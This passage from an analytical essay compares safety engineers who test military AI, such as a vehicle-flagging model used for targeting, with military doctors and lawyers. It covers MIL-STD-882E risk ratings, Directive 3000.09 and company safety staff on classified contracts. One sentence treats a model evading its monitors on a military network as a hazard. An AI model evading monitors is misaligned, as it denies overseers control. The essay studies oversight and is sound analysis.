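Knowledge may provide one. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI are responsible for any use in conflict that they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never thought of it. They leave out systems designed for the military, so applying their argument to the model that flags vehicles in drone video is an inference. It seems a safe one, because foreseeing failures is a safety engineer's job and trouble with snow is easy to foresee. Trusilo and Danks add that developers can reduce their responsibility by taking steps against the harm, such as testing and monitoring. Reporting that nobody has tested the model in winter would presumably count as such a step.

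Engineering codes put public safety first, so the public at home is another candidate for the role of patient, but it is too large and divided to resemble one. Some citizens want the system next month, others never want it, and all have an interest in being defended. A duty to the public gives engineers a good reason not to mislead the officials who answer to the public, but much less guidance on how long a command should wait for a test.

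Commanders who rely on the test report have the most direct relationship with the engineer. They ask for the engineer's judgement, act on it and usually can't check it. If the commander is the patient, the nearest medical rule is informed consent, under which the doctor explains the risks and the patient decides. The engineer would then have a duty to inform the commander fully and no right to overrule the decision. An important flaw in this comparison is that a patient accepts risks to his own body, while a commander accepts risks on behalf of soldiers and civilians who have not agreed to them.

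### Depending on a judgement that is itself uncertain

The claim about dependence holds at least as well for engineers as for doctors. A patient can describe his symptoms and seek a second opinion. Civilians filmed by a secret AI system don't know it exists, so they can't report its errors or ask for an independent review, and classification prevents most outsiders from doing one.

A safety engineer's judgement is often less certain than a doctor's, because medicine has a long record of trials and outcomes, while testers are still working out methods for some kinds of AI. An engineer who reports that a system's error rate in winter is unknown is still giving an expert judgement, but a commander may reasonably give it less weight than a measured hazard. Such a report is easier to verify, however, because anyone with access to the test records can check whether they include snow.

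### Whether an honest finding serves the command

Commanders have reasons to override experts, including the danger to soldiers waiting for the equipment. But many apparent conflicts between safety and the mission are really conflicts between safety and haste. Reade (2023) argues similarly in *Whose side are you on* that military doctors who keep to the same ethics as civilian doctors give their own troops better care, make it easier for their army to operate in a host country and improve relations after the war. He concedes that fighting troops don't always see the advantage immediately.

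The argument extends to engineers, although Reade doesn't discuss them. A commander who strikes a farmer's truck because a tool wrongly flagged it has wasted a munition and probably made enemies, while the real target is still on the road. The commander wanted a tool that finds military vehicles, so a warning that it may not find them in winter is useful to the mission.

Commanders also have a legal stake in honest testing. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's war crime if they knew of it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Defense Department's law of war manual accepts that commanders can be criminally responsible for such failures. *Attracting Commercial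 Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) concludes that command responsibility and the ban on indiscriminate attacks apply to military AI, though their application is "relatively novel and potentially untested".

This stake is limited, because a model is not a subordinate and an honest mistake about a target is not normally a war crime. Still, a commander who had read that 84% of the flags were for civilian vehicles, and who ordered strikes on them without further checks, could hardly plead ignorance. Under the same rule, a careless commander may be tempted not to ask for the winter figure, because it is harder to blame someone for ignoring information they never had. An engineer who reports the gap in writing removes that excuse, so the officer who receives the warning may not welcome it, even though it serves the army.

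Sometimes the mission requires speed. If the enemy will attack in four weeks, a system that arrives in three months is useless, and a demand for winter tests conflicts with the commander's goal. Honest information about the missing tests still helps, because the commander can field the model now and give analysts more time to review each flag when there is snow on the ground.

McKay (2013), an Army doctor writing in *Military Medicine*, questions whether there are two loyalties at all. She examined 35 situations in war and peace, many as ordinary as an ankle sprain or a request for bunion surgery. She concluded that military medicine is a single, independent profession and that the tensions between patient and army "compose the very heart" of it. By the same reasoning, defence safety engineering could be a single profession whose purpose is to reconcile speed with safety. That fairly describes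 much of the daily work, in which engineers negotiate fixes and rank hazards, but it doesn't help an engineer whose superior wants a figure of 2% that no test supports.

### Weapons are meant to harm

A more basic objection is that the purpose of medicine is health, while weapons are built to kill and destroy. Reade lists using medical knowledge to enhance weapons as one of the ways doctors have breached their responsibilities. An engineer whose job is to improve a targeting model is therefore doing a kind of work that a military doctor should not do.

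The usual reply is that safety engineers work on unintended harm. They would investigate a mistaken strike on a civilian truck, but not a strike on a correctly identified military vehicle, whether or not the war is justified. In practice, intended and unintended harm are hard to separate. The interlocks in the NSPE case protected troops, but the equipment also let them load munitions faster and more reliably, which made the weapons more lethal.

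AI can have the same effect. Suppose an engineer cuts the vehicle model's error rate on civilian vehicles from 2% to 1%, and the command is so pleased that it films twice as many vehicles. Each civilian driver is safer, but the model still wrongly flags 198 civilian vehicles (1% of 19,800), and the number of targets it correctly flags for the army doubles from 95 to 190.

Writers on engineering ethics disagree about what follows from this. Johnson, a philosopher of technology, describes a "guns for hire" view, on which engineers should offer their skills to anyone who will pay for them, presumably within the law. Fichtelberg rejects this view. He compares an engineer who cites loyalty to an employer with a soldier who says he was following orders, and argues that neither excuse overrides the moral limits on war. Even *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a philosophical defence of the weapons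 industry, argues that the industry's laws and ethics codes sometimes need "supplementing by more general moral reflection". The NSPE board found it ethical for the engineer to finish the project and then turn down further munitions work, but it expressly declined to judge the ethics of war.

The objection rules out a duty modelled fully on medicine. Doctors must treat wounded enemies according to need, so their duty extends to both sides. The system is most likely to harm the people in the 100 military vehicles, but hardly anyone thinks its safety engineer should put them first. Engineers still have a duty to report hazards honestly, because that duty doesn't depend on whether they approve of the weapon, so a pacifist and an enthusiast who test the same model should report the same error rate.

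### Article 16 and the doctor's legal standing

Doctors also have legal protection that engineers lack. Article 16 of Additional Protocol I forbids anyone to punish a person for medical activities that are compatible with medical ethics, whoever benefits from them. Nobody may compel people engaged in medical activities to act "contrary to the rules of medical ethics", or prevent them from doing what those rules require. With some exceptions, nobody may force them to give information about the sick and wounded if they believe it would harm the patients. Reade interprets these provisions as placing medical ethics above all of a clinician's other duties, including duties as an officer.

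This protection is part of a wider bargain in the Geneva Conventions. An enemy may not attack military medical staff, who in return must stay out of the fighting and treat people according to clinical need. They may carry weapons only to defend themselves and their patients. The bargain also covers support staff whose main role is to enable care, such as ambulance drivers and biomedical technicians. It doesn't cover army veterinarians. Reade presumes that the drafters saw treating horses and working dogs as helping the war effort, much like repairing equipment.

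An engineer who maintains ventilators in a field hospital may have protected status. But one who tests a targeting model hasn't promised to stay out of the war effort, and can't easily claim the protection given to people who do. Any protection for that engineer would need a different justification.

American doctors have less protection than the comparison suggests. The United States signed the protocol in 1977, but President Reagan called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" and declined to seek ratification. The *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019) collects the government's official positions on each article. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found Article 16 militarily unacceptable to the extent that it limited a government's power to set the conditions of medical care for enemy fighters. They also worried that its ban on compulsion would give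 medical staff a new defence at courts martial. A nurse on trial for disobedience, for example, might argue that the order had required her to break medical ethics.

The US government accepts that nobody should attack medical units and their staff, but this protects them from the enemy, not from their own commanders. Some international lawyers consider the ban on compulsion to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty, but the US government does not call it that in the statements on Article 16 that Richard collected.

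An engineer in uniform has even less to rely on. In another case, the NSPE board considered an Army reservist called up as a design engineer. It called the right to follow one's conscience a fundamental human right and said that he kept his ethical obligations as an engineer. He could raise concerns within the chain of command, but he generally could not resign or report to an outside body. The board concluded that military law would "effectively regulate" his behaviour, a result that Article 16 was written to prevent for medical staff.

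### The lawyer who advises on targets

Military lawyers are a closer comparison in some respects. Until the Second World War, states relied mainly on manuals to teach soldiers the law, according to *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Article 82 of the same protocol now requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The United States accepts Article 82, although it objects to many other parts of the protocol. Defense Department policy calls for qualified legal advisers at all levels of command, and American targeting doctrine has them review the choice of targets.

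Military lawyers work in much the same position as safety engineers. Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, says that they should warn commanders about unlawful plans and suggest alternatives, even if nobody has asked. They therefore need access to the commander, enough rank and experience, and some distance from the normal chain of command. They advise commanders but don't replace them. Dinstein says Israel is the exception, because its military lawyers can veto commanders' decisions in practice.

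A U.S. Army lawyer reviewing a target has no patient either, and represents the Army, not the people near the target. Federal statutes still forbid any Defense Department officer or employee to interfere with the independent advice of each service's top lawyer, because commanders need to know the law even when they would prefer a different answer. Commanders also need to know a system's error rates, even when they would prefer different ones, so engineers can have a good claim to independence without having a patient. This is an inference from the lawyers' position, not an established legal principle.

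Other rules recognise the lawyer's two roles more directly. A section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibilities of a subordinate attorney*, refers to a military lawyer's "unique dual role as a commissioned officer and attorney". A related Navy rule, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids superiors to give a lawyer a bad evaluation merely for exercising professional judgement on behalf of an individual client. Because the rule concerns individual clients, it helps a lawyer who defends a sailor at trial more than one who advises an admiral on targets.

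Lawyers can also be punished for bad advice. The U.S. Army's conduct rules for lawyers, *AR 27-26* (2025), allow the Army to refer violations to the lawyers' licensing authorities. Dinstein thinks that a lawyer who wrongly dismisses doubts about a target could face charges as an accomplice to a war crime. He thinks the commander who relied on the advice in good faith should not be convicted unless the advice was manifestly wrong. A false test report could plausibly also lead a commander to order an unlawful strike while believing it lawful. Whether a court would treat the engineer as an accomplice is an open question.

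The comparison is weaker on what the expert can conclude. If a lawyer correctly tells a commander that a strike is illegal, the commander must not order it. An engineer who reports a 5% error rate describes a risk but does not establish that anyone must avoid it, so the commander has more room to disagree with an engineer than with a lawyer.

The lawyers' protections have not always worked either. Ivey (2020), in *The Ethical Midfield in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that national security lawyers who advise on AI may come under pressure to "get to yes". Ivey, a US Navy commander, gives the example of the memos that government lawyers wrote after the attacks of September 2001 to justify harsh interrogation. The memos defined torture so narrowly that physical pain had to match the pain of injuries such as organ failure, and mental harm had to last months or years. This gave the government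 the widest possible latitude. An engineer could similarly count a wrong flag as an error only if it led to a strike, which would remove most of the 198 wrong flags from the report.

Cohen (2025) argues in a law review article that Army lawyers should not have to give advice that may affect their own promotion. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) lists the firing of the Army's top lawyer without cause among the "unprecedented challenges" facing military lawyers. Protect Democracy is an advocacy group that wants Congress to strengthen the lawyers' independence, but the firing illustrates a weakness in the law, because a ban on interfering with advisers' opinions protects advisers less if the government can replace them.

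Independence can also protect excessive caution. Ivey quotes Senator Bob Graham, who told a 2002 hearing that the country could not accept lawyers who rejected lawful operations just to be safe. Engineers can make the same mistake, because they may be blamed for an accident but are unlikely to be blamed for deaths that delivering a system earlier would have prevented.

### Two versions of the vehicle model

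Suppose the army uses the vehicle model to protect its own supply convoys. Drivers take a road if the model has flagged no military vehicles near it, so the dangerous error is a miss. If snow reduces the model's detection rate from 95% to 80%, it misses 20 of the 100 military vehicles instead of five, and any of those 20 could be used to ambush a convoy.

Now suppose the army uses the same model to choose targets in a foreign country. Detection stays at 95% in winter, but the model produces the 495 wrong flags assumed earlier. If hurried analysts miss 4% of those errors, they pass on about 20 civilian vehicles as targets. Both versions produce the same number of dangerous errors, but the medical argument applies differently to each version.

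| Part of the argument | Errors endanger friendly convoys | Errors endanger foreign civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Special duty to identifiable people | Fairly strong, because the engineer may know the unit and serves the same armed forces | Weak, because there is no relationship |
| Dependence on judgement they can't check | Partial, because drivers learn from ambushes and can complain to their officers | Almost complete, because civilians don't know the model exists |
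| Command's reasons to override | Mixed, because the same troops bear the risks of both using the model and waiting for it | Stronger, because soldiers gain from speed while civilians bear the risk |

A commander who chooses between two dangers to a convoy is acting for soldiers in their care, somewhat as a guardian chooses for a patient. The commander has no similar standing to choose for foreign civilians, although the law of war requires commanders to take account of them. Those civilians also have no vote and no officer to complain to. The safety engineer may be the only person in the programme whose job is to measure the danger to them.

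The special duty is therefore weakest where people most need protection, which is a serious fault in an argument that starts from it. A better argument for engineers starts from the fact that the commander relies on the finding and the people at risk cannot check it. This argument supports a narrower conclusion than the medical one. Engineers would have a protected duty to report hazards honestly to whoever decides, but no general duty to put any group first. In both versions, an engineer would have to report the missing winter tests.

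This narrower duty protects the civilians less than a doctor's duty protects a patient. The doctor treating the soldier with the head injury can refuse to certify him fit for patrol. But the engineer has met the duty to report once the commander has read an accurate account of the winter risk, even if the commander uses the model to choose targets the same day.

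## Professional judgement and the commander's right to accept risk

System safety practice in the US military already divides the work between experts and decision-makers. An engineer identifies a hazard, rates how bad it could be and how likely it is, and proposes ways to reduce it. A named official then accepts or refuses the remaining risk. MIL-STD-882 sets the rules for rating hazards. Its current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 edition (882E) as amended in September 2023, and it applies throughout the Defense Department.

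### How an engineer rates a hazard

A 2012 briefing for the NDIA, a defence industry association, lists the eight steps of the process in order. Programme staff document their approach to safety, identify hazards, assess the risk of each, look for ways to reduce it, apply them, and check that they worked. An official then accepts and documents the remaining risk, and the programme tracks the hazard for as long as the system is in service.

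Engineers should design a hazard out if they can, and rely on warnings and training only when nothing better is practical. For the model that flags vehicles in drone video, software that shuts the model off in snow would therefore rank above a warning on the analyst's screen.

There are four categories of severity. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone or disable them totally and permanently. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A marginal one could make someone miss a day of work, and anything less is negligible. Each category also has equivalent levels of financial loss and environmental damage. The highest category starts at a single death, so a hazard that could kill one driver is rated the same as one that could kill a busload of people.

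Probability has five levels, plus "eliminated", which the 2012 edition of *MIL-STD-882E* added for hazards that no longer exist. The verbal descriptions refer to the life of an item. A probable accident will happen several times in that life, for example, and a remote one is unlikely but possible. An appendix offers numerical bands for engineers who have data. Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

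| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

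The "remote" band is oddly wide. According to a 2005 NDIA briefing on the previous edition, which used the same limits for this band, the committee that chose the numbers had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time. It therefore skipped from one in a thousand to one in a million, a figure that came from munitions work and "seemed unapproachable". As a result, two engineers whose estimates for a hazard differ by a factor of several hundred can both honestly rate it "remote".

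Separate department instructions, not the standard, determine who may accept each level of risk. Under the 2020 instruction on engineering defence systems, a service's acquisition executive, its top procurement official, accepts high risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepts serious risks, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. A representative of the future users must also agree to any high or serious risk. In November 2025 the department began replacing program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives".

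"The commander's right to accept risk" is a simplification. Before a system is fielded, procurement officials sign most of the risk acceptances, and the command that will use it takes part through the users' representative. Commanders take over responsibility for accepting risk once they have the system and must decide where and when to use it.

### From "probable" to "remote"

Suppose snow causes the vehicle model to flag a civilian truck, an analyst passes the flag on, and a strike kills the driver. This hazard is catastrophic because it results in a death. The standard defines an accident as an event that causes unintentional death or damage, and it makes no exception for foreign civilians.

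In the winter example, hurried analysts forwarded about 20 civilian vehicles for every 10,000 the drones filmed. Suppose later checks prevent a strike on all but one in 500 of these, and the system is used for only one winter and films 10,000 vehicles. The expected number of mistaken strikes is 20/500, or 0.04, so the chance of at least one is about 4%. That counts as "probable", so the risk is high and the acquisition executive has to sign.

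Someone could instead divide by the number of vehicles filmed. The chance of a mistaken strike is then four in a million per vehicle, which falls in the "remote" band. The risk drops to serious and a less senior official can sign, although the snow, the model and the analysts are the same. The engineer should use the 4%, because the descriptions refer to the life of the item, not each use of it.

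| Worst outcome | Rated "probable" | Rated "remote" |
|---|---|---|
| Death | High: acquisition executive | Serious: program executive officer |
| Permanent partial disability | High: acquisition executive | Medium: programme manager |

Lowering a hazard's probability rating has a larger effect when the worst outcome is a disabling injury. The programme manager, who also has to deliver on time, can then accept the risk without the users' agreement. For a catastrophic hazard, changing the rating from "probable" to "occasional" has no effect, because the risk is high either way.

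The figures in the example are guesses, so an engineer who believes that the later checks are much better than they suggest may honestly rate the hazard as remote. The rating becomes dishonest when the engineer chooses it because of whose signature it requires.

### How the standard rates software

Engineers seldom have a reliable failure rate for new software, so they rate it by how much control it has. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the subject, describes this assessment as part of the mandatory process. There are five categories:

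- Autonomous software controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can reliably step in before an accident.
- Semi-autonomous software leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent an accident.
- Redundant fault-tolerant software needs someone or something else to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions with several independent checks in place.
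- Influential software gives operators safety-related information, but they don't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
- The last category is for software with no effect on safety.

The category and the severity of the hazard together determine how much analysis and testing the software needs. At the most demanding level, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At the least demanding level that still affects safety, they run only safety-specific tests.

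If the programme leaves some of this work undone, the standard assigns a default risk level. For a catastrophic hazard, that level is high if the software is autonomous or semi-autonomous, serious if it is fault-tolerant and medium if it is influential. An engineer can therefore assign a risk level to the vehicle model even if they cannot give its error rate in winter. The programme manager must then pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

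The choice of category is debatable. A supplier would probably call the vehicle model influential, since an analyst reviews every flag. An engineer who knew that the analyst had 20 seconds per flag might call it semi-autonomous, because a wrong flag could lead to a strike unless the analyst caught it at once. The programme manager could accept the risk from the missing winter tests under the supplier's category, but under the engineer's that decision would go to the acquisition executive.

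The method also suits older software better than machine learning, because an engineer learns little from reading the code of a model whose behaviour comes from its training data. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out that even a small change to that data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret.

### The case for letting officials decide

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, was a pioneer of quantitative risk analysis. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) report in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that he believed a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. He saw experts deciding how much risk others should bear as a sign of an autocratic society. If safety engineers could veto a weapon, they would be making national policy even though no one chose them to do so and voters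 could not remove them. A Defense Secretary, by contrast, answers to the president and Congress.

Starr also thought the decision should reflect public values, and that military organisations give too much weight to the welfare of the regime and too little to individuals. His argument therefore supports elected control of the armed forces more than the authority of any particular colonel or procurement official. It is also weaker for classified systems, because voters can't judge decisions they don't know about.

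Officials also know more about the mission. An engineer assesses the danger from wrongly flagged targets, while a commander may know that the enemy is about to attack, that another sensor can confirm each target, or that the drones will be deployed somewhere warm for the winter. If the errors occur only in cold weather, the warm deployment would make the engineer's concern irrelevant.

Delay can also kill people. Suppose that analysts who search the video by eye find 60 of the 100 military vehicles, while the model finds 95, and that one in ten missed vehicles goes on to kill a soldier. Waiting for the winter tests would then lead to 3.5 more soldiers' deaths for every 10,000 vehicles filmed, compared with 0.04 mistaken strikes from fielding the model now. On those figures, a commander could reasonably field the model, and an engineer who blocked it would probably cause more deaths.

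But if the later checks stop only half of the wrong targets, there will be about ten mistaken strikes. The commander can't tell these two situations apart without an honest estimate of how well the checks work.

### Where the right to accept risk ends

A commander may accept a risk but may not alter the engineer's finding about it. Acceptance applies to a particular risk, so an official who signs for a "remote" hazard that the engineer found to be "probable" hasn't accepted the actual risk. If the commander orders the rating changed, the people further up who rely on the report lose their chance to decide whether to accept that risk.

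A commander may still question an estimate, produce contrary evidence or ask for a second assessment, and an engineer who learns something new should change the rating. The department may also formally approve different definitions or a different matrix for a programme. A new matrix can change which risks count as acceptable, but not the test results. The Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center issued a tailored version of the standard, under which staff must reduce risk to a level acceptable to the appropriate authority.

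Commands rarely put pressure on a finding by ordering the engineer to change a number, but they may limit testing to clear weather. A command controls the budget and schedule, so it can make that choice. The report must then state that nobody tested the model in snow, and the official who signs it accepts the model for clear weather only. If the command later relies on that report to fly in snow, it is treating untested conditions as safe.

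An engineer with a three-week deadline can gather less evidence and can honestly deliver a thinner report, but in the rush, the gaps may go unreported. The default risk levels for unfinished software work help prevent this, because the rating then reflects the missing tests.

An engineer who disagrees may refuse to sign. Officials with the authority to do so can still go ahead, provided the file records the refusal and the reasons. In a civilian program, this process failed before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous shuttle launch. NASA managers objected to the advice but were unwilling to launch against it. A Thiokol executive then told the vice-president of engineering to "take off your engineering hat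 and put on your management hat", and the company reversed its recommendation. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so another vice-president did. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA could have overruled Thiokol and taken responsibility. Instead Thiokol changed its advice, although its engineers had no new evidence that launching in the cold was safe. NASA's top launch officials never learned how strongly the engineers had objected.

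Exclusion from meetings is harder to detect, because the written finding stays intact. A programme manager might brief the acquisition executive alone and describe a probable death as remote. Engineers don't have to be invited to every meeting, but they need some way to learn what the official heard. A copy of the signed acceptance would usually be enough, since it would show which rating the official had relied on.

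### The Army's memo on its command network

In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, called a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control "very high risk". Anduril was building the system with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies to connect soldiers, sensors and commanders and give them AI tools. The Army could not control who saw what, monitor what users did or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance. One application had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

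Reuters and Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported on the memo in early October. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the review was part of a process that had helped the Army find and reduce vulnerabilities. Anduril said the report gave an outdated account of the programme, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

The memo was about security rather than accidents, and a senior official wrote it, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior test engineer. But Chiulli stated the finding plainly, and the Army continued the programme while it dealt with the problems. If Garciga's account is right, this was a reasonable use of command authority, because early prototypes often have serious flaws and reviews are meant to find them. However, the Army does not normally publish such reviews, and the public learned of the rating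 from reporters, so outsiders can't easily check whether the repairs were good enough.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main policy on AI in weapons is the Defense Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires system safety work that follows MIL-STD-882E, realistic testing, and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

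The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, don't need this review. Some supervised defensive systems, such as those that intercept incoming missiles, are also exempt.

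The directive addresses the winter problem fairly directly. The armed forces must watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, and an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if the change takes it outside its original approval. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the separate sections that require testing and compliance with MIL-STD-882E.

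The vehicle model would escape the senior review in any case. If it is part of a weapon system, it counts as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects each target. If it only helps intelligence analysts, it may not be a weapon system, and the directive would then not apply. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the department close this sort of gap by treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

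The directive gives no number for how safe a weapon must be. It requires the armed forces to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this does not mean "never engaging targets". It also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which implies that these thresholds did not yet exist in 2023.

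These rules may not last. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would offset the risk if the new version compressed testing. However, the memorandum also orders common testing standards for high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

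The 90 days ended on 3 September, but on 23 September Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage senior review as current policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that a Senate defence bill would write some of the testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the department to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

### Speed against "imperfect alignment"

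Hegseth had already given the department a general rule for this trade-off in his memo of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. The Navy's AI strategy later repeated the trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

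Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board could apparently waive much of what they require, though not the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapon programmes. He also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The January memo requires the department to measure deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but not accidents.

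A Defense Secretary is entitled to decide how much risk the department should take. Engineers and lawyers can be too cautious, and the Secretary may be correcting for that. The memo does not instruct engineers to rate a hazard "remote" when they judge it "probable".

Risk acceptance normally concerns one hazard in one system, after someone has rated it, but Hegseth reached a general conclusion about AI before anyone had rated most of the systems it covers. That conclusion may be right for a chatbot that drafts memos but wrong for a model that selects targets. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, objects that the strategy turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". An engineer who reports that the winter tests are missing can now look like a blocker, even when the commander would want to know.

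Waivers also can't produce evidence. Wood and Hamilton support faster fielding, but they argue that reducing bureaucracy will not remove the basic difficulty of testing machine learning. A supplier can sometimes finish the next version before testers finish with the last one. If the winter tests of the vehicle model take three months and a new version arrives every 30 days, the results will describe a model that the supplier has already replaced three times. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review happens during development. The advisers would give input only when the company wanted it, which makes the plan easy for companies to accept but limits what it can guarantee.

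### Whether AI companies' tests can support a risk rating

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry. In their account, safety engineers ask how a particular system could harm people or its surroundings in a particular use, while AI companies often use "safety" to mean alignment, or limits on what a model could help someone do in any setting.

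Their main example is the safety case. In established practice, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The evidence has to meet a target that someone has already justified. They say Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses the safety case to help set the target. Companies also claim, for example, that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define a catastrophe or give an acceptable probability.

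Engineers use a scale of safety integrity levels to express how reliably a system must perform. A system at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it has to work, and one at the highest level 0.001% to 0.01%. As a rough illustration, the vehicle model's 2% error rate on civilian vehicles would fall in the lowest band. If analysts miss 4% of the wrong flags, the model and the analysts together pass on 0.08% of civilian vehicles, which is two bands better. In winter, the model's error rate rises to 5% and the combined figure to 0.2%, one band worse than in clear weather. The winter figure assumes that analysts still miss only 4% of the wrong flags, and they may miss more if the snow confuses them too.

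The example supports much of the argument. An engineer can't tell from the model's score alone how often the whole system will fail, and a general benchmark is even less informative. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and no test exists for vehicles in general. An engineer could not use a high score on puzzles, or a long list of harmful prompts that a model refused, to choose the row of the risk matrix for a civilian truck in the snow.

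Their claim that MIL-STD-882 defines "thresholds for acceptable risk" is less convincing, because no rating in its matrix prohibits fielding a system. A high rating means that a more senior official must decide whether to accept the risk. Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical limit either. AI companies' general evaluations do lack the hazard-by-hazard ratings that defence safety work requires, but the military has no fixed limit on acceptable deaths for them to meet.

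The paper also relies mainly on published frameworks, so it can't show what companies do for a particular classified deployment. Khlaaf and Myers West are too quick to treat the companies' concerns as a distraction. A model that evaded its monitors on a military network would be a hazard under MIL-STD-882E like any other, and an engineer would want evidence of how likely that was.

Neither side can easily produce a rating alone. Khlaaf and Myers West note that companies keep secret how they build their models and the military classifies how it uses them. For the vehicle model, the company knows what was in the training data, but the government has the winter footage and knows how often analysts fail to notice a wrong flag.

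## Safety staff of AI companies in classified military work

An AI company employee with a security clearance may learn both how the company trained a model and how the armed forces use it. In February 2026, OpenAI presented such employees as one of the safeguards in its agreement with the Defense Department, and the role of cleared safety researchers became part of a public argument about who controls military AI.

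The researcher answers to three parties. The employer pays the salary, wants to keep the contract and has promised to enforce certain limits. The government decides what the researcher may see and wants a model that does what its officers ask. Members of the public can't inspect the system, but OpenAI has told them that its staff provide "additional assurance" against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The researcher's silence can mislead them if they take it to mean that all is well.

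Some company staff may work close to operations. The Intercept sued the government to obtain its military contracts with four AI companies. According to its report *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), a February document lets OpenAI send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. A section headed "System Oversight" may set out what the safety researchers can do, but the government redacted all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that the companies' arrangements differ, because The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks.

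The companies also forecast the dangers of their own products. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department and agreed to run risk forecasting exercises for it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that the public needed independent assessments. The department still has a reason to ask the companies, because their staff may be the only people who know much about an unreleased model.

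### "Any lawful use" and the known contracts

An "any lawful use" term in a contract lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put this term in every contract for AI services. If a contract sets no other limits on use, a researcher who sees a lawful but reckless use has no contractual ground to object.

OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms by May, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Anthropic had not, and much of what is known about its earlier terms comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's lawsuit against the department.

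| Term | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026, as reported | Anthropic, before the break in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes, with clauses on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Any lawful purpose; the model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | A relaxed usage policy that still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
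| Control of the safety stack | OpenAI has "full discretion" | Google must change its filters at the government's request | Anthropic trained the model but could not alter it once deployed |
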